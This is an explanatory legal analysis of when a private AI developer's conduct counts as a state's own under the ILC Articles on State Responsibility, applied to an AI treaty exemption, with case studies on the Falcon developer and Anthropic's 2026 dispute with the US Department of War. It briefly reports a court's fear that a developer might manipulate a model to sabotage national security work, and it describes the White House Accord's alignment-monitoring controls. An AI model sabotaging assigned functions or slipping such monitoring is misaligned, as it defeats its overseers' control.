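# When a private AI developer counts as the state: attribution rules in international law and exemptions in an AI treaty

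## What does it mean to attribute a company's conduct to a state?

In international law, attribution means treating an act or omission as a state's own. "States can act only by and through their agents and representatives", as the Permanent Court of International Justice put it in 1923, so the law needs rules for telling who acts for the state and who acts on their own account. This is easy to tell for a minister who signs an order, but harder for a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models and sells them to an army. Most of the rules for such cases appear in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), which lawyers often call the Articles. The Commission is a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly set up to codify and develop international law.

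The Articles concern when a state is responsible for breaking international law. A treaty on AI could raise a similar question, because the governments negotiating it may want to exempt their own systems and would then have to distinguish the state's own developers from private ones. (A developer here is the organisation that trains an AI model, whether a company, a public institute or a government body.) The attribution rules are a natural place to look for a dividing line, but the Commission did not deal with AI companies in 2001, and lawyers have published little on using its rules in this way. Most conclusions about AI developers are therefore inferences from the rules.

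### Two conditions for a breach

Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it under international law breaches one of its international obligations. This conduct can be an action or an omission. One of the Commission's examples of an omission is the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which Albania was held responsible for mines in its waters because it knew, or must have known, that they were there and did not warn other states. The Articles do not generally require that the state intended harm or caused damage, but the obligation in question may require either.

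Attribution and breach are independent conditions. A national weather service's forecasts are acts of the state but not breaches of its obligations. A private company's software may do serious damage abroad without being an act of any state.

Lawyers make a related distinction between primary rules, which set out what a state must do or refrain from doing, and secondary rules, which determine when the state is responsible for a failure and what follows from it. Roberto Ago, the jurist who gave the project its basic structure, insisted on keeping the two apart, and the Articles deal with secondary rules. Suppose a treaty forbids its member states to train AI models above a certain size. The ban, the size limit and any exceptions are primary rules. If a company in a member state trains a larger model, the secondary rules determine whether the training counts as the state's own act.

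An exemption for a state's own systems would be a primary rule, because it limits what the treaty requires. The Commission left the interpretation of primary rules to the law of treaties. It did not consider an exemption of this kind, but its approach implies that the Articles do not automatically govern the exemption's meaning.

### Why private conduct usually stays private

The general rule in international law is that private conduct is not, as such, conduct of the state. The Commission noted that the law could in theory attribute to a state everything its citizens, residents and companies do, and gave two reasons why it does not. The rule limits responsibility to conduct that engages the state as an organisation, and it respects the autonomy of people who act on their own account and without a public authority behind them.

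The Commission traced the rule to the Tellini affair of 1923, in which unknown attackers in Greece murdered the chairman and several members of an international commission marking the border between Greece and Albania. The killing was a private act, and a committee of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it has neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to pursue, arrest and try the criminals.

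Applied to AI, the rule means that a developer's place of incorporation is not enough. If a company decides for commercial reasons to release a model, both of the Commission's reasons support treating the release as the company's own act. They have less force when officials had a hand in the decision, and the exceptions to the rule are for cases of roughly that kind. Five of the Articles matter most for companies:

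- **Article 4:** the conduct of an organ, meaning a person or body that is part of the state's own machinery, by law or in fact.
- **Article 5:** the conduct of a body that is not an organ but that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority (public powers of a kind that state organs normally use), when it acts in that capacity.
- **Article 7:** the conduct of an organ or an empowered body acting in its official capacity, even if it exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions.
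- **Article 8:** the conduct of a person or group who in fact acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- **Article 11:** conduct that the state acknowledges and adopts as its own, to the extent that it does so.

The remaining rules in the same chapter are unlikely to matter for an AI company. They concern organs that one state lends to another, people who step in when the official authorities have collapsed, and insurrections. Unless a state has given a specific undertaking or guarantee, it is not responsible for the conduct of people or bodies that none of the chapter's rules cover.

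The Commission stressed that attribution rests on legal criteria and that a factual causal link is not enough. For example, a government may have licensed a data centre that a company needed to train its model. The licence makes the government one cause of the model's existence, but it does not settle whether the training was an act of the state.

The Commission defined attribution as attaching "a given action or omission" to a state, rather than classifying an entity as public or private. Article 4 comes closest to classification, since being an organ is a continuing status. Under Article 5, the company must be acting in its public capacity "in the particular instance". Under Article 8, the instructions or control must relate to the conduct in question, and Article 11 covers conduct only to the extent that the state adopts it. If a company screens travellers at a border under statutory powers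 and also sells a chatbot to the public, the screening could be conduct of the state while the chatbot business stays private.

This causes no trouble for a court looking back at one incident. An AI treaty would probably have to work differently, because its inspectors would want to know in advance, and for more than a single act, whether a given developer or model was subject to the treaty's duties.

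### The legal standing of the Articles

The Articles took almost half a century to write. The International Law Commission's *State responsibility*, a guide to the drafting history, lists reports by five successive rapporteurs, from F. V. García-Amador in 1956 to James Crawford in 2001. García-Amador concentrated on injuries to foreigners. The Commission adopted the final text on 3 August 2001, the date given in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The UN General Assembly took note of the text on 12 December 2001 in a resolution adopted without a vote, *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (2001). Taking note of a text does not make it a treaty, and no state has ever ratified the Articles.

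The Articles' authority comes instead from customary international law, the unwritten law formed by what states consistently do out of a sense of legal duty. It binds states even if they have signed no treaty. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, recalled that the Articles reflect custom "in many respects" and described the rule on state organs as well established. Governments disagree about how far the rest reflects custom. In *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee*, delivered for the United States in October 2025, Thornton (2025) maintained that certain articles go beyond existing custom but did not identify them. The United Kingdom's statement in the same debate, *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025), described the text as a mixture of existing law and proposals for developing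 it. Neither government specifically questioned the attribution rules, and Thornton said that states rely on many of the articles as an authoritative guide when attributing wrongful acts. A negotiator can reasonably treat the core attribution rules as law, but the less central ones call for more care.

Thornton was speaking in a debat that has gone on since 2001 over whether to turn the Articles into a convention. According to the UN Sixth Committee's *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, supporters argued in October and November 2025 that negotiations would put all states on an equal footing and make the law more certain, and several wanted to add procedures for settling disputes. Opponents, including the American and British delegations, feared that reopening the text would upset a careful balance and weaken rules that courts already apply. After a working group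 met three times, the committee adopted a resolution without a vote that put off the decision and returned the question to its agenda in 2028. The General Assembly passed it as resolution 80/159 on 15 December 2025, according to the UN Sixth Committee's *Resolutions and decisions adopted by the General Assembly*. For 2026, the resolution offered only informal discussion and encouragement to mark the Articles' twenty-fifth anniversary.

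States can agree on different rules in a particular treaty without waiting for a convention, because the Articles are mostly residual, meaning they apply where states have not agreed otherwise. The International Court of Justice set a fairly demanding standard for such an agreement in its climate opinion. A treaty displaces the general rules on responsibility only where it contains a special rule that is actually inconsistent with them or shows a discernible intention to exclude them. The Court examined the Paris Agreement's provisions on loss and damage, compliance and dispute settlement, and found no such intention. By the same reasoning, drafters of an AI treaty who want their own test for when a state is responsible for a developer's conduct would do well to write it into the treaty.

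### Responsibility without attribution

Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps against harm by private actors. A state can breach this duty even when the private conduct is not attributed to it. In the Commission's example, private individuals seize an embassy. The host state is responsible for any failure to take all necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it, but not for the seizure itself.

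The International Court of Justice reasoned in the same way about companies that emit greenhouse gases. States have a duty to regulate them, and a state that fails to do so is responsible for that failure, so the question of attributing the companies' conduct "does not arise". Similarly, a government might owe reparation for ignoring a known danger from a wholly private AI laboratory, if international law already obliged it to prevent that kind of harm. How far such duties of due diligence extend is uncertain. The International Law Commission took up due diligence in 2025, after a proposal published by the United Nations the year before listed AI development among the newer fields where it is relevant (International Law Commission, *Due diligence in international law*). Mario Oyarzábal, a member of the Commission, agreed in July 2026 that it was too early to say whether due diligence is a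 primary or a secondary rule, though most states that addressed the point in the climate proceedings had linked it to primary obligations (Oyarzábal (2026), *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*).

### An exemption for the state's own AI

A state-owner exemption is a treaty clause that frees AI systems from some or all of the treaty's duties because a state owns, develops or operates them. The following clause is invented, and comes from no treaty or draft:

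> This treaty does not apply to AI systems developed or operated by a Party.

A Party is a state that has agreed to be bound by the treaty. The exemption clearly covers a model that a defence ministry trains and runs on its own computers. Suppose a private company trains the model at its own expense, adapts it to the ministry's orders and sells a second version to the public. On a narrow reading, the company is not a Party, so the treaty still applies to whatever it develops unless the ministry itself operates it. On a wide reading, one government contract might exempt all of the company's models. The attribution rules offer a way to choose between these readings, although the International Law Commission wrote them to assign responsibility, not to define the state for other purposes.

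## Could an AI developer be an organ of the state?

Everything that an organ does in its official capacity counts as the state's own conduct. If a developer were an organ, this rule would cover its work on consumer products as well as its military contracts. A developer can be an organ either because domestic law makes it one or because it depends so completely on the state that international law disregards its formal independence.

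In each case, the possible organ is the developer, not its model. The International Law Commission used "person or entity" to refer to natural and legal persons, from a single office holder to a whole department. An AI system without legal personality therefore cannot be an organ, however much official work it does.

### Organs under domestic law

Under Article 4(1), the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, whatever the organ's functions or rank, and whether it belongs to the central government or to a territorial unit such as a province. Under Article 4(2), an organ "includes any person or entity which has that status" in the state's internal law.

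The first step is therefore to look at domestic law. If a statute makes an AI laboratory a department of a ministry, the laboratory is an organ. Often, however, domestic law does not settle the question. It may contain no list of organs, or it may use "government" only for the head of state and the cabinet. The Commission would then consider the body's powers and its relation to other public bodies, looking at practice as well as legislation.

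Any body that domestic law recognises as an organ is one, but because the definition uses the word "includes", a body that domestic law does not recognise may be one too. The Commission chose the word so that a state could not avoid responsibility for a body that "does in truth act as one of its organs" by refusing to call it one. Its example was the police, who in some countries have a special status independent of the executive but are still organs in international law. A state also cannot avoid responsibility because a body has separate legal personality. Ministries and state corporations often have their own accounts and liabilities, but the Commission regarded this as internal subdivision that other states can ignore. The Commission was concerned about states that disown their organs, whereas a state that named new organs to widen a treaty exemption would raise the opposite problem.

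An organ's commercial acts are also attributed to the state. When the Commission asked governments in the 1990s whether it matters if an organ's act is sovereign or commercial, all those that replied said it does not. A ministry that signs or breaks a contract performs an act of the state, although breaking a contract is not in itself a breach of international law. A state laboratory selling chatbot subscriptions would likewise be acting as the state.

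The main limit is that the organ must be acting in an official capacity, which matters mostly for individuals. In the Mallén case of 1927, a claims commission set up by Mexico and the United States considered two acts by the same official. It treated the first as private but attributed the second to the state because he had used his office, even though he had abused it.

### Acts against orders

Under Article 7, an organ's conduct is still attributed to the state when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. In the leading case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national named Caire, failed, took him to the local barracks and shot him. The French-Mexican claims commission held Mexico responsible, even assuming that the officers had acted beyond their authority and against a superior's order, because they had acted under cover of their official status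 and used means that status gave them.

In 1898 the Spanish government defended such a rule on the practical ground that in most cases nobody could prove whether an agent had acted on orders. The Commission therefore asked whether the person acted with apparent authority. It added that it may be unnecessary to distinguish official from private conduct when abuses are systematic or recurrent, such that the state knew or ought to have known of them and should have stepped in.

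By inference, if the staff of a state laboratory trained a model that their minister had forbidden in writing, the training would still be an act of the state. The case would be harder if a researcher copied the model and sold it for personal gain. The sale looks private, but the Caire officers also wanted money, and a claimant would point out that the researcher had access to the model only through an official post.

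### Organs in fact

The second route is for bodies that have no official status. The International Court of Justice recognized it in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States over the contras, armed groups fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua argued that the United States had recruited, paid and commanded the contras, and that they had no real autonomy. The Court asked whether the contras depended so heavily on the United States, and were under such close US control, that the law should treat them as a US organ.

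The Court found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the main contra force. The Central Intelligence Agency had also chosen or approved the force's political leaders, according to a former member of the leadership. The Court regarded the selection and payment of leaders as one of several signs that the force partly depended on the United States.

The argument failed on both dependence and control. Congress had ended authorisation for military aid from 1 October 1984, and by Nicaragua's own account the contras went on fighting, so the Court could not find that they depended completely on the aid. The Court did accept that they had been completely dependent in the early years, and that a government which can cut off aid has a potential for control. But it could not establish how far the United States had used that potential, and it saw no clear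 evidence of control "in all fields". On this reasoning, a state's power to ruin an organisation is not enough to prove that the state controls it.

The International Court of Justice returned to the test in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), usually called the Bosnian Genocide case. Bosnian Serb forces had massacred Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica in July 1995, and Bosnia argued that those forces were organs of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, which later became Serbia and Montenegro.

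Bosnia first argued that officers in the Bosnian Serb army were Yugoslav organs under domestic law, noting that Belgrade paid their salaries and had processed the promotion of their commander, Ratko Mladić. The Court replied that paying the officers did not automatically make them Yugoslav organs. The president of Republika Srpska, the Bosnian Serbs' self-declared state, had appointed them to their commands, and without evidence to the contrary the Court presumed that their orders came from there too. Bosnia also produced two intercepted messages describing a paramilitary unit called the Scorpions as part of Serbia's interior ministry. The respondent identified the senders as Bosnian Serb police officials, and neither message was addressed to Belgrade. The Court did not accept the messages as proof of the unit's status in 1995.

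Bosnia then argued that all these forces were organs in fact. The Court confirmed that a body can count as a state organ, whatever its legal status, if it acts in "complete dependence" on the state and is ultimately no more than its instrument. Otherwise, states could avoid responsibility by acting through bodies whose independence was fictitious. But the Court called such cases exceptional and required proof of a particularly great degree of state control.

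The Bosnian Serbs did not meet that standard. The Court acknowledged that they had powerful political, military and logistical ties with Belgrade and could not have carried out their most significant military activities without Yugoslav support. But Yugoslav and Bosnian Serb leaders had disagreed over strategic options, which the Court considered evidence, at the very least, that the Bosnian Serbs had a "qualified, but real, margin of independence". The Court had no material showing that the Scorpions were completely dependent, and a British general testified that paramilitary groups from Serbia would have been under Mladić's command.

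The margin of independence is the most useful part of the judgment for a lawyer looking at companies. Even a narrow margin was enough to keep a body from being an organ in fact, and a body could have that margin while relying on the state for money and equipment. The Court also assessed the margin "at the relevant time", so a body could be an organ in fact in one year and not in another. The separate, narrower question of whether the state had effective control of a particular operation arises only for bodies that fail the complete dependence test.

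### A research institute under a government council

The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trains the Falcon language models. It is a far stronger candidate for organ status than a private company because it is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body.

Deciding whether the institute is an organ of the state starts with the legal instrument that created it, because its place under the council does not quite settle the question. If the instrument makes the institute a unit of the council, the institute is an organ in law. If it sets up a separate legal person, the Commission's approach requires looking at the institute's powers and how it works in practice. Relevant facts would include whether the council appoints the institute's directors and can overrule their research plans, and whether the staff are public servants. If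 the institute turns out to be a publicly funded body that runs its own affairs, it would have to pass the complete dependence test, and funding alone would not be enough for that.

If the institute is an organ of Abu Dhabi, one of the seven emirates that make up the United Arab Emirates, its conduct is conduct of the United Arab Emirates, because under Article 4 the conduct of a territorial unit's organ is conduct of the whole state. The Commission applied this rule even where a federal constitution gives the central government no power to make the unit comply with international law. In the LaGrand case of 1999, for example, the International Court of Justice held that the governor of Arizona had to comply with the international undertakings of the United States.

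If Falcon's developer were an organ of the state, publishing a Falcon model for anyone to download would be an act of the state, and so would licensing one to a bank. Using the model would not make the bank an organ.

### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, is a private developer with close ties to the U.S. government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes those ties in detail, and the facts it sets out are largely undisputed. The order refers to the Department of Defense by its newer name, the Department of War.

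American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month vetting process. In July 2025 the department awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms of use for the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used its models.

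In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic remove all the restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. According to the local station WFMD, the department's spokesman said it wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor autonomous weapons without human involvement. On that account, the disagreement was more about who would set the terms than about any planned use.

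At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. According to the district court, he said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

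Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two different statutes. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that Judge Rita Lin in California made a first ruling in the company's favour on 26 March. On 27 August the district court gave judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and gone beyond what the procurement statute allowed. It also noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

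The second case went the other way. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused in April to suspend the designation under the other statute. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, which lets the department go on removing Claude and barring its use in defence work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

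### Can a company that refuses be completely dependent?

The American judges were applying American law and had no reason to ask whether Anthropic was an organ under Article 4. So the answer has to be inferred, but the inference is fairly safe.

Domestic law does not support treating Anthropic as a state organ. Anthropic is a company that sold a service to the government, and neither a security clearance nor a large contract makes a supplier part of the administration. The case for complete dependence is also weaker for Anthropic than for the Bosnian Serbs, whose disagreements with Belgrade were over strategic options, between allies fighting on the same side. Anthropic publicly refused its government's central demand, held to the refusal under threat of severe penalties and then took the government to court. Its independence was certainly real, though perhaps qualified, since it had already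 given up most of its restrictions.

Even the ruling for the government supports this conclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from performing national security functions, as Huamani reported. That fear makes sense only if the company can act on its own judgment, which an instrument of the state cannot do. The California court, however, found no basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model.

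In the Nicaragua judgment, the United States had a potential for control over the contras because it could cut off their support, but the Court wanted evidence that it had used that potential to direct them. The same test answers the objection that Anthropic's independence lasts only as long as the government tolerates it. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and the government threatened to override its refusal altogether by using the Defense Production Act. The government did use its leverage, and the company still did not comply. Anthropic also kept working after it lost government business, much as the contras fought on after the aid stopped. By August, the district court observed, officials were discussing collaboration with Anthropic on a new model,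 Mythos.

The objection has more force for future cases. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If companies came to fear such punishment, open refusals would become rare, and a court would lose its clearest evidence that a company is independent. The court still could not treat a company's agreement as proof of dependence. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Those vendors may have found the terms acceptable, as an independent company is free to do.

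If the Technology Innovation Institute is a state organ in law, it would remain one after defying its government, because its status comes from domestic law. Article 7 attributes an organ's conduct to the state even when the organ disobeys instructions. A private company is not an organ in law, so its defiance is evidence that it was never the state's instrument.

The military's use of Claude is still conduct of the United States, because the department is an organ of the state. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Training the model and setting the terms of sale remain Anthropic's own conduct. This is also true for Claude Gov, because Article 4 applies to persons and entities, and a model built for the government is a product of its developer.

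Much more would have to change before Anthropic became an organ in fact. The government might install its directors, pay for nearly all of its computing power, decide which models it trained and forbid it to serve anyone else. Any one of these would probably not be enough, since neither selecting the contras' leaders nor paying Bosnian Serb officers was. Together they could be enough if there was also evidence that officials actually directed all of the company's work and that its objections no longer had any effect. Compulsion under the Defense Production Act would fall well short, because it would override the company's decisions on one set of services and leave it to run the rest of its business. A subsidiary that worked only for the government could be a closer case, because the test can apply to one entity in a corporate group without applying to its parent.

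Congress could reach the same result more directly by turning Anthropic into a government department. The company would then legally be an organ of the state, and a refusal like the one in February 2026 would be an act of the United States.

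## When does a private AI developer exercise governmental authority?

A company that is not a state organ can still act for the state in part of its work. Under Article 5, it does so when a law of the state gives it governmental authority and the company is using that authority in the particular instance.

The International Law Commission wrote the rule for bodies that exercise public powers in place of state organs, and for former state corporations that kept some public or regulatory functions after privatisation. The Commission meant the rule to cover public corporations and agencies and, "in special cases", private companies.

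Article 5 does not require proof that the state controlled the company, because it also covers companies that use their public powers at their own discretion. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 is strong evidence against complete dependence, but it would be irrelevant under Article 5. If a statute had given Anthropic public powers, its use of them would be conduct of the United States even if the government disagreed with how the company used them.

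### Police powers and train tickets

The Commission illustrated the second condition with a railway company to which the state has granted certain police powers. The company's conduct is an act of the state when it uses those powers, but private when it sells tickets or buys rolling stock. The German government had used a similar example before the Hague Conference of 1930, where states tried to codify this area of law. It argued that it should make no difference in international law whether a state polices an area itself or entrusts the job to an autonomous body, and it applied the same argument to private railways with their own police forces.

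The Commission uses private prison guards as an example of a company exercising governmental power through a contract. A government may hire a security firm to guard prisoners, but the staff's authority to detain and discipline them comes from a court's sentence or the prison regulations, not from the contract itself. Airlines are another example, since some states delegate certain powers over immigration control or quarantine to them.

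Under Article 7, a guard who punishes a prisoner more harshly than the regulations allow is still acting for the state, as long as the guard is acting in that role.

### What makes a power governmental?

The Commission did not define governmental authority. It thought that, beyond a certain limit, what counts as governmental depends on a society's history and traditions. It gave four factors to consider: the content of the powers, how the law confers them, the purposes they serve, and how accountable the company is to the government for using them.

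All four pointers point towards the prison firm exercising governmental authority. It holds people against their will, which private persons normally have no power to do. It gets that power from public law, uses it to carry out a court's punishment, and would normally answer to the prison authorities. A caterer in the same prison may also have a government contract, a public purpose and inspectors visiting its kitchen, but it has no power over the prisoners. The Commission did not rank the pointers or say how many a company must satisfy. The comparison with the caterer suggests that the content of the power matters most, because purpose and accountability alone would make a great many suppliers agents of the state.

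According to the Commission, a company can fall under Article 5 even if national law classifies it as private, the state owns none of its shares and the executive does not control it. By the same reasoning, a company that the state owns outright may have no governmental authority.

### Why permission is not enough

For Article 5 to apply, the Commission required that the law "specifically authorize the conduct as involving the exercise of public authority". It excluded activity that the law merely permits as part of its general regulation of the community. Otherwise Article 5 would cover most of the economy, because nearly everything a large company does is subject to some law, and much of it needs a licence. The Commission also excluded powers that the law gives to citizens or residents generally, such as the right to use force in self-defence. It therefore called the bodies under Article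 5 "a narrow category".

AI developers are already subject to a good deal of law that regulates them without giving them governmental authority, and may soon be subject to more. A permit for a data centre lifts a restriction on building, and a statute requiring developers to test their models before release would impose a duty on them. A developer that complied with either would be obeying the government without exercising any of the state's powers.

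### Three arbitral awards

Investment tribunals have often applied these ideas to companies. A foreign investor may deal only with a state-owned corporation, but an investment treaty lets the investor bring a claim only against the state. The three cases below went to the World Bank Group's International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID). ICSID awards bind only the parties, and later tribunals can depart from them.

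In *Maffezini v. Spain* (2000), an Argentine investor had set up a chemicals business in Galicia with SODIGA, a regional development corporation. Spain argued that SODIGA was an ordinary commercial company even though state bodies owned part of it. The tribunal applied a structural test and a functional test. Under the structural test, state ownership or control created a presumption, which Spain could rebut, that SODIGA was a state entity. Under the functional test, the tribunal considered whether SODIGA's functions were governmental, normally reserved to the state, or of a kind that private businesses do not usually carry out. SODIGA had a public mission to develop Galicia's industry, and the tribunal accepted at the jurisdictional stage that it was, on the face of it, a state entity.

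The tribunal still had to decide whether each of SODIGA's acts was an act of Spain. Maffezini complained that SODIGA had given him poor advice on the cost of the project, and the tribunal treated the advice as commercial. But a SODIGA official had moved 30 million pesetas from Maffezini's personal account to the chemicals business, as a loan he had not properly agreed to. The tribunal considered the transfer part of SODIGA's public functions, attributed it to Spain and awarded him compensation.

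The ruling on the loan is the weakest part of *Maffezini* as a guide to Article 5. Moving money between accounts requires no public power, and the tribunal based its ruling on SODIGA's mission. It also used an earlier draft of the Articles, and the final commentary, published a year later, gives ownership much less weight than the structural test did.

*Jan de Nul v. Egypt* (2008) took a stricter approach. Two Belgian companies had won a contract to widen and deepen parts of the Suez Canal. They said that the Suez Canal Authority had misled them about the quantity and type of material they would have to dredge (fDi Intelligence, *In Dispute Egypt cleared of breaching bilateral investment treaty*). After years in the Egyptian courts, they brought a claim for US$80 million (Vis-Dunbar, 2008, *Belgium dredging companies fail in arbitration against Egypt*).

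The canal authority could issue decrees on navigation and charge ships for passage, so the tribunal readily found the first condition met. The claim failed on the second condition because the authority had run the tender and managed the contract like any customer trying to get dredging done at a good price. The Belgian companies pointed out that public procurement law governed the tender and that the canal was a public service. The tribunal answered that the test was whether the authority had used governmental power, and that it had used none against them.

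*Hamester v. Ghana* (2010) concerned the Ghana Cocoa Board, a statutory corporation that regulates much of the country's cocoa trade. The board had formed a joint venture with a German company, Hamester, to modernise and run a cocoa-processing factory, and the partners disagreed over the price and supply of beans. The tribunal found that the board was not a state organ but had some governmental authority. It then examined each act Hamester complained of, asking whether the board had used that authority or behaved as any commercial partner might. It found that the board had acted as a commercial partner in the dispute over beans, and it dismissed the claims. Cocoa is central to Ghana's economy, but the tribunal held that serving a general public interest does not make an act attributable to the state.

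Under the approach in *Jan de Nul* and *Hamester*, giving an AI company one public power would leave most of its business private, even if the rest were called a national mission. *Maffezini* leaves more room to argue from the company's mission, which is one reason a government that wanted to bring a developer under a state-owner exemption would probably cite it.

### Is training a frontier model a governmental function?

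None of the three awards concerned AI, so the answer is again an inference. The commentary refers to functions "of a public character normally exercised by State organs", and the difficulty is mostly in deciding what "normally" covers.

The best argument that training is governmental is based on security. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, companies agreed to monitor their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Protecting the public from such threats is traditionally the state's task. A developer that decides what its model can do is in effect making national security decisions, and these may affect more people than the decisions of many ministries.

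Countries also differ in who trains AI models. In Abu Dhabi, the research arm of a government council trains the Falcon models. The Commission allowed for national traditions, so a tribunal might see advanced training as a public function in a country where public institutes did all of it. This argument is weaker in the United States, where private companies do most advanced training.

On the other hand, training a model requires no power over other people. A developer buys chips, collects data and runs computations, which anyone with enough money and skill may do. In the railway example, this is closer to buying rolling stock than to making an arrest. An activity that private businesses routinely carry out for profit is also unlikely to count as governmental under *Maffezini*'s functional test.

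The security argument would also count too many activities as governmental. Private companies build fighter aircraft, which matter a great deal to national security, but designing one is not usually thought of as governing. An air force more clearly exercises governmental authority when it decides to use the aircraft. The US government's use of Claude Gov differs from Anthropic's training of it in the same way.

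The arguments against treating a private developer's work as an exercise of governmental authority are stronger, at least where the market for models is mainly private. A tribunal that disagreed would still have to find a law empowering the developer to exercise that authority, and a supply contract like Anthropic's would not be enough.

The answer could change if a state reserved the training of very large models to itself and then assigned the work to a company by statute. Training would then be a function "normally reserved to the State", in the words of *Maffezini*. A tribunal following *Jan de Nul* might still hesitate to call it governmental authority, because a monopoly does not change the nature of the work. A shop assistant selling whisky under a state alcohol monopoly, for example, is hardly exercising public power. Drafters who wanted Article 5 to cover the AI company would be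 safer giving it express powers than relying on the monopoly.

### Vetting users and helping to make official decisions

Developers could take on other work that looks much more like government. Suppose a statute requires a permit to use any model with advanced hacking abilities, and lets a developer issue or refuse the permits. A refusal would bar the applicant from every such model, including competitors' models. The power would come from a statute and serve public security, and the developer would presumably have to account for its decisions to a ministry. All four pointers favour attribution, so a wrongful refusal would probably be conduct of the state.

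A developer that vets its customers is usually not exercising governmental authority. If it checks identities because the law forbids sales to sanctioned buyers, it is following a rule that applies to sellers in general, and it still chooses its own customers within the limits the state has set. A duty to report suspicious users to the police would not change this. The question would be harder to decide if the law let the developer demand information from people who had never agreed to its terms, because an ordinary seller cannot compel strangers to answer questions.

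Article 5 is also hard to apply to official decisions, because a state organ is usually involved already. On the day of the accord, President Trump also unveiled America.gov, which *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) called "an AI-powered front door to federal services". If a federal agency runs such a site and the site wrongly turns someone away, the error is the agency's conduct, which Article 4 attributes to the state. Article 5 is not needed, and the company that supplied the model has not exercised governmental authority merely by building it.

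If a statute instead required a company to run the model and make binding decisions on benefit claims itself, those decisions would fairly clearly fall under Article 5. It would not matter that software produced them, because the company would hold the power and use the model to exercise it.

The hardest arrangement lies between these two. An official signs every recommendation that a company's model makes, so the decisions are still formally the agency's, and a person wrongly refused a benefit can rely on Article 4. Suppose the company then adjusts the model, and thousands of claims that would have succeeded now fail. The company has shaped the decisions, but no law gives it the power to decide, so on a strict reading the first condition fails and the adjustment is private conduct. The state must still answer for the refusals, so this hardly affects the claimant, but it would matter under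 a treaty exemption that depended on whether the developer itself was acting for the state.

Attributing the decisions to the state would not automatically attribute the training behind them. The Commission required the company's conduct to relate to the exercise of its governmental authority. Training a general model and later adapting it to benefit claims is again like a railway buying rolling stock. When a company has statutory power to apply the eligibility rules, teaching a model those rules is much closer to exercising that power, because it determines who gets the benefit. A tribunal could reasonably attribute that stage to the state and treat the rest as private.

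### Does the White House Accord confer public power?

The accord is the most prominent recent arrangement between the American government and AI developers. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page text, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", calls for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends), and that keep it from hacking other systems
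- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems are fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the others

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the government announced no way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In early December the companies agreed dates with the government's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors' work has no deadline (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

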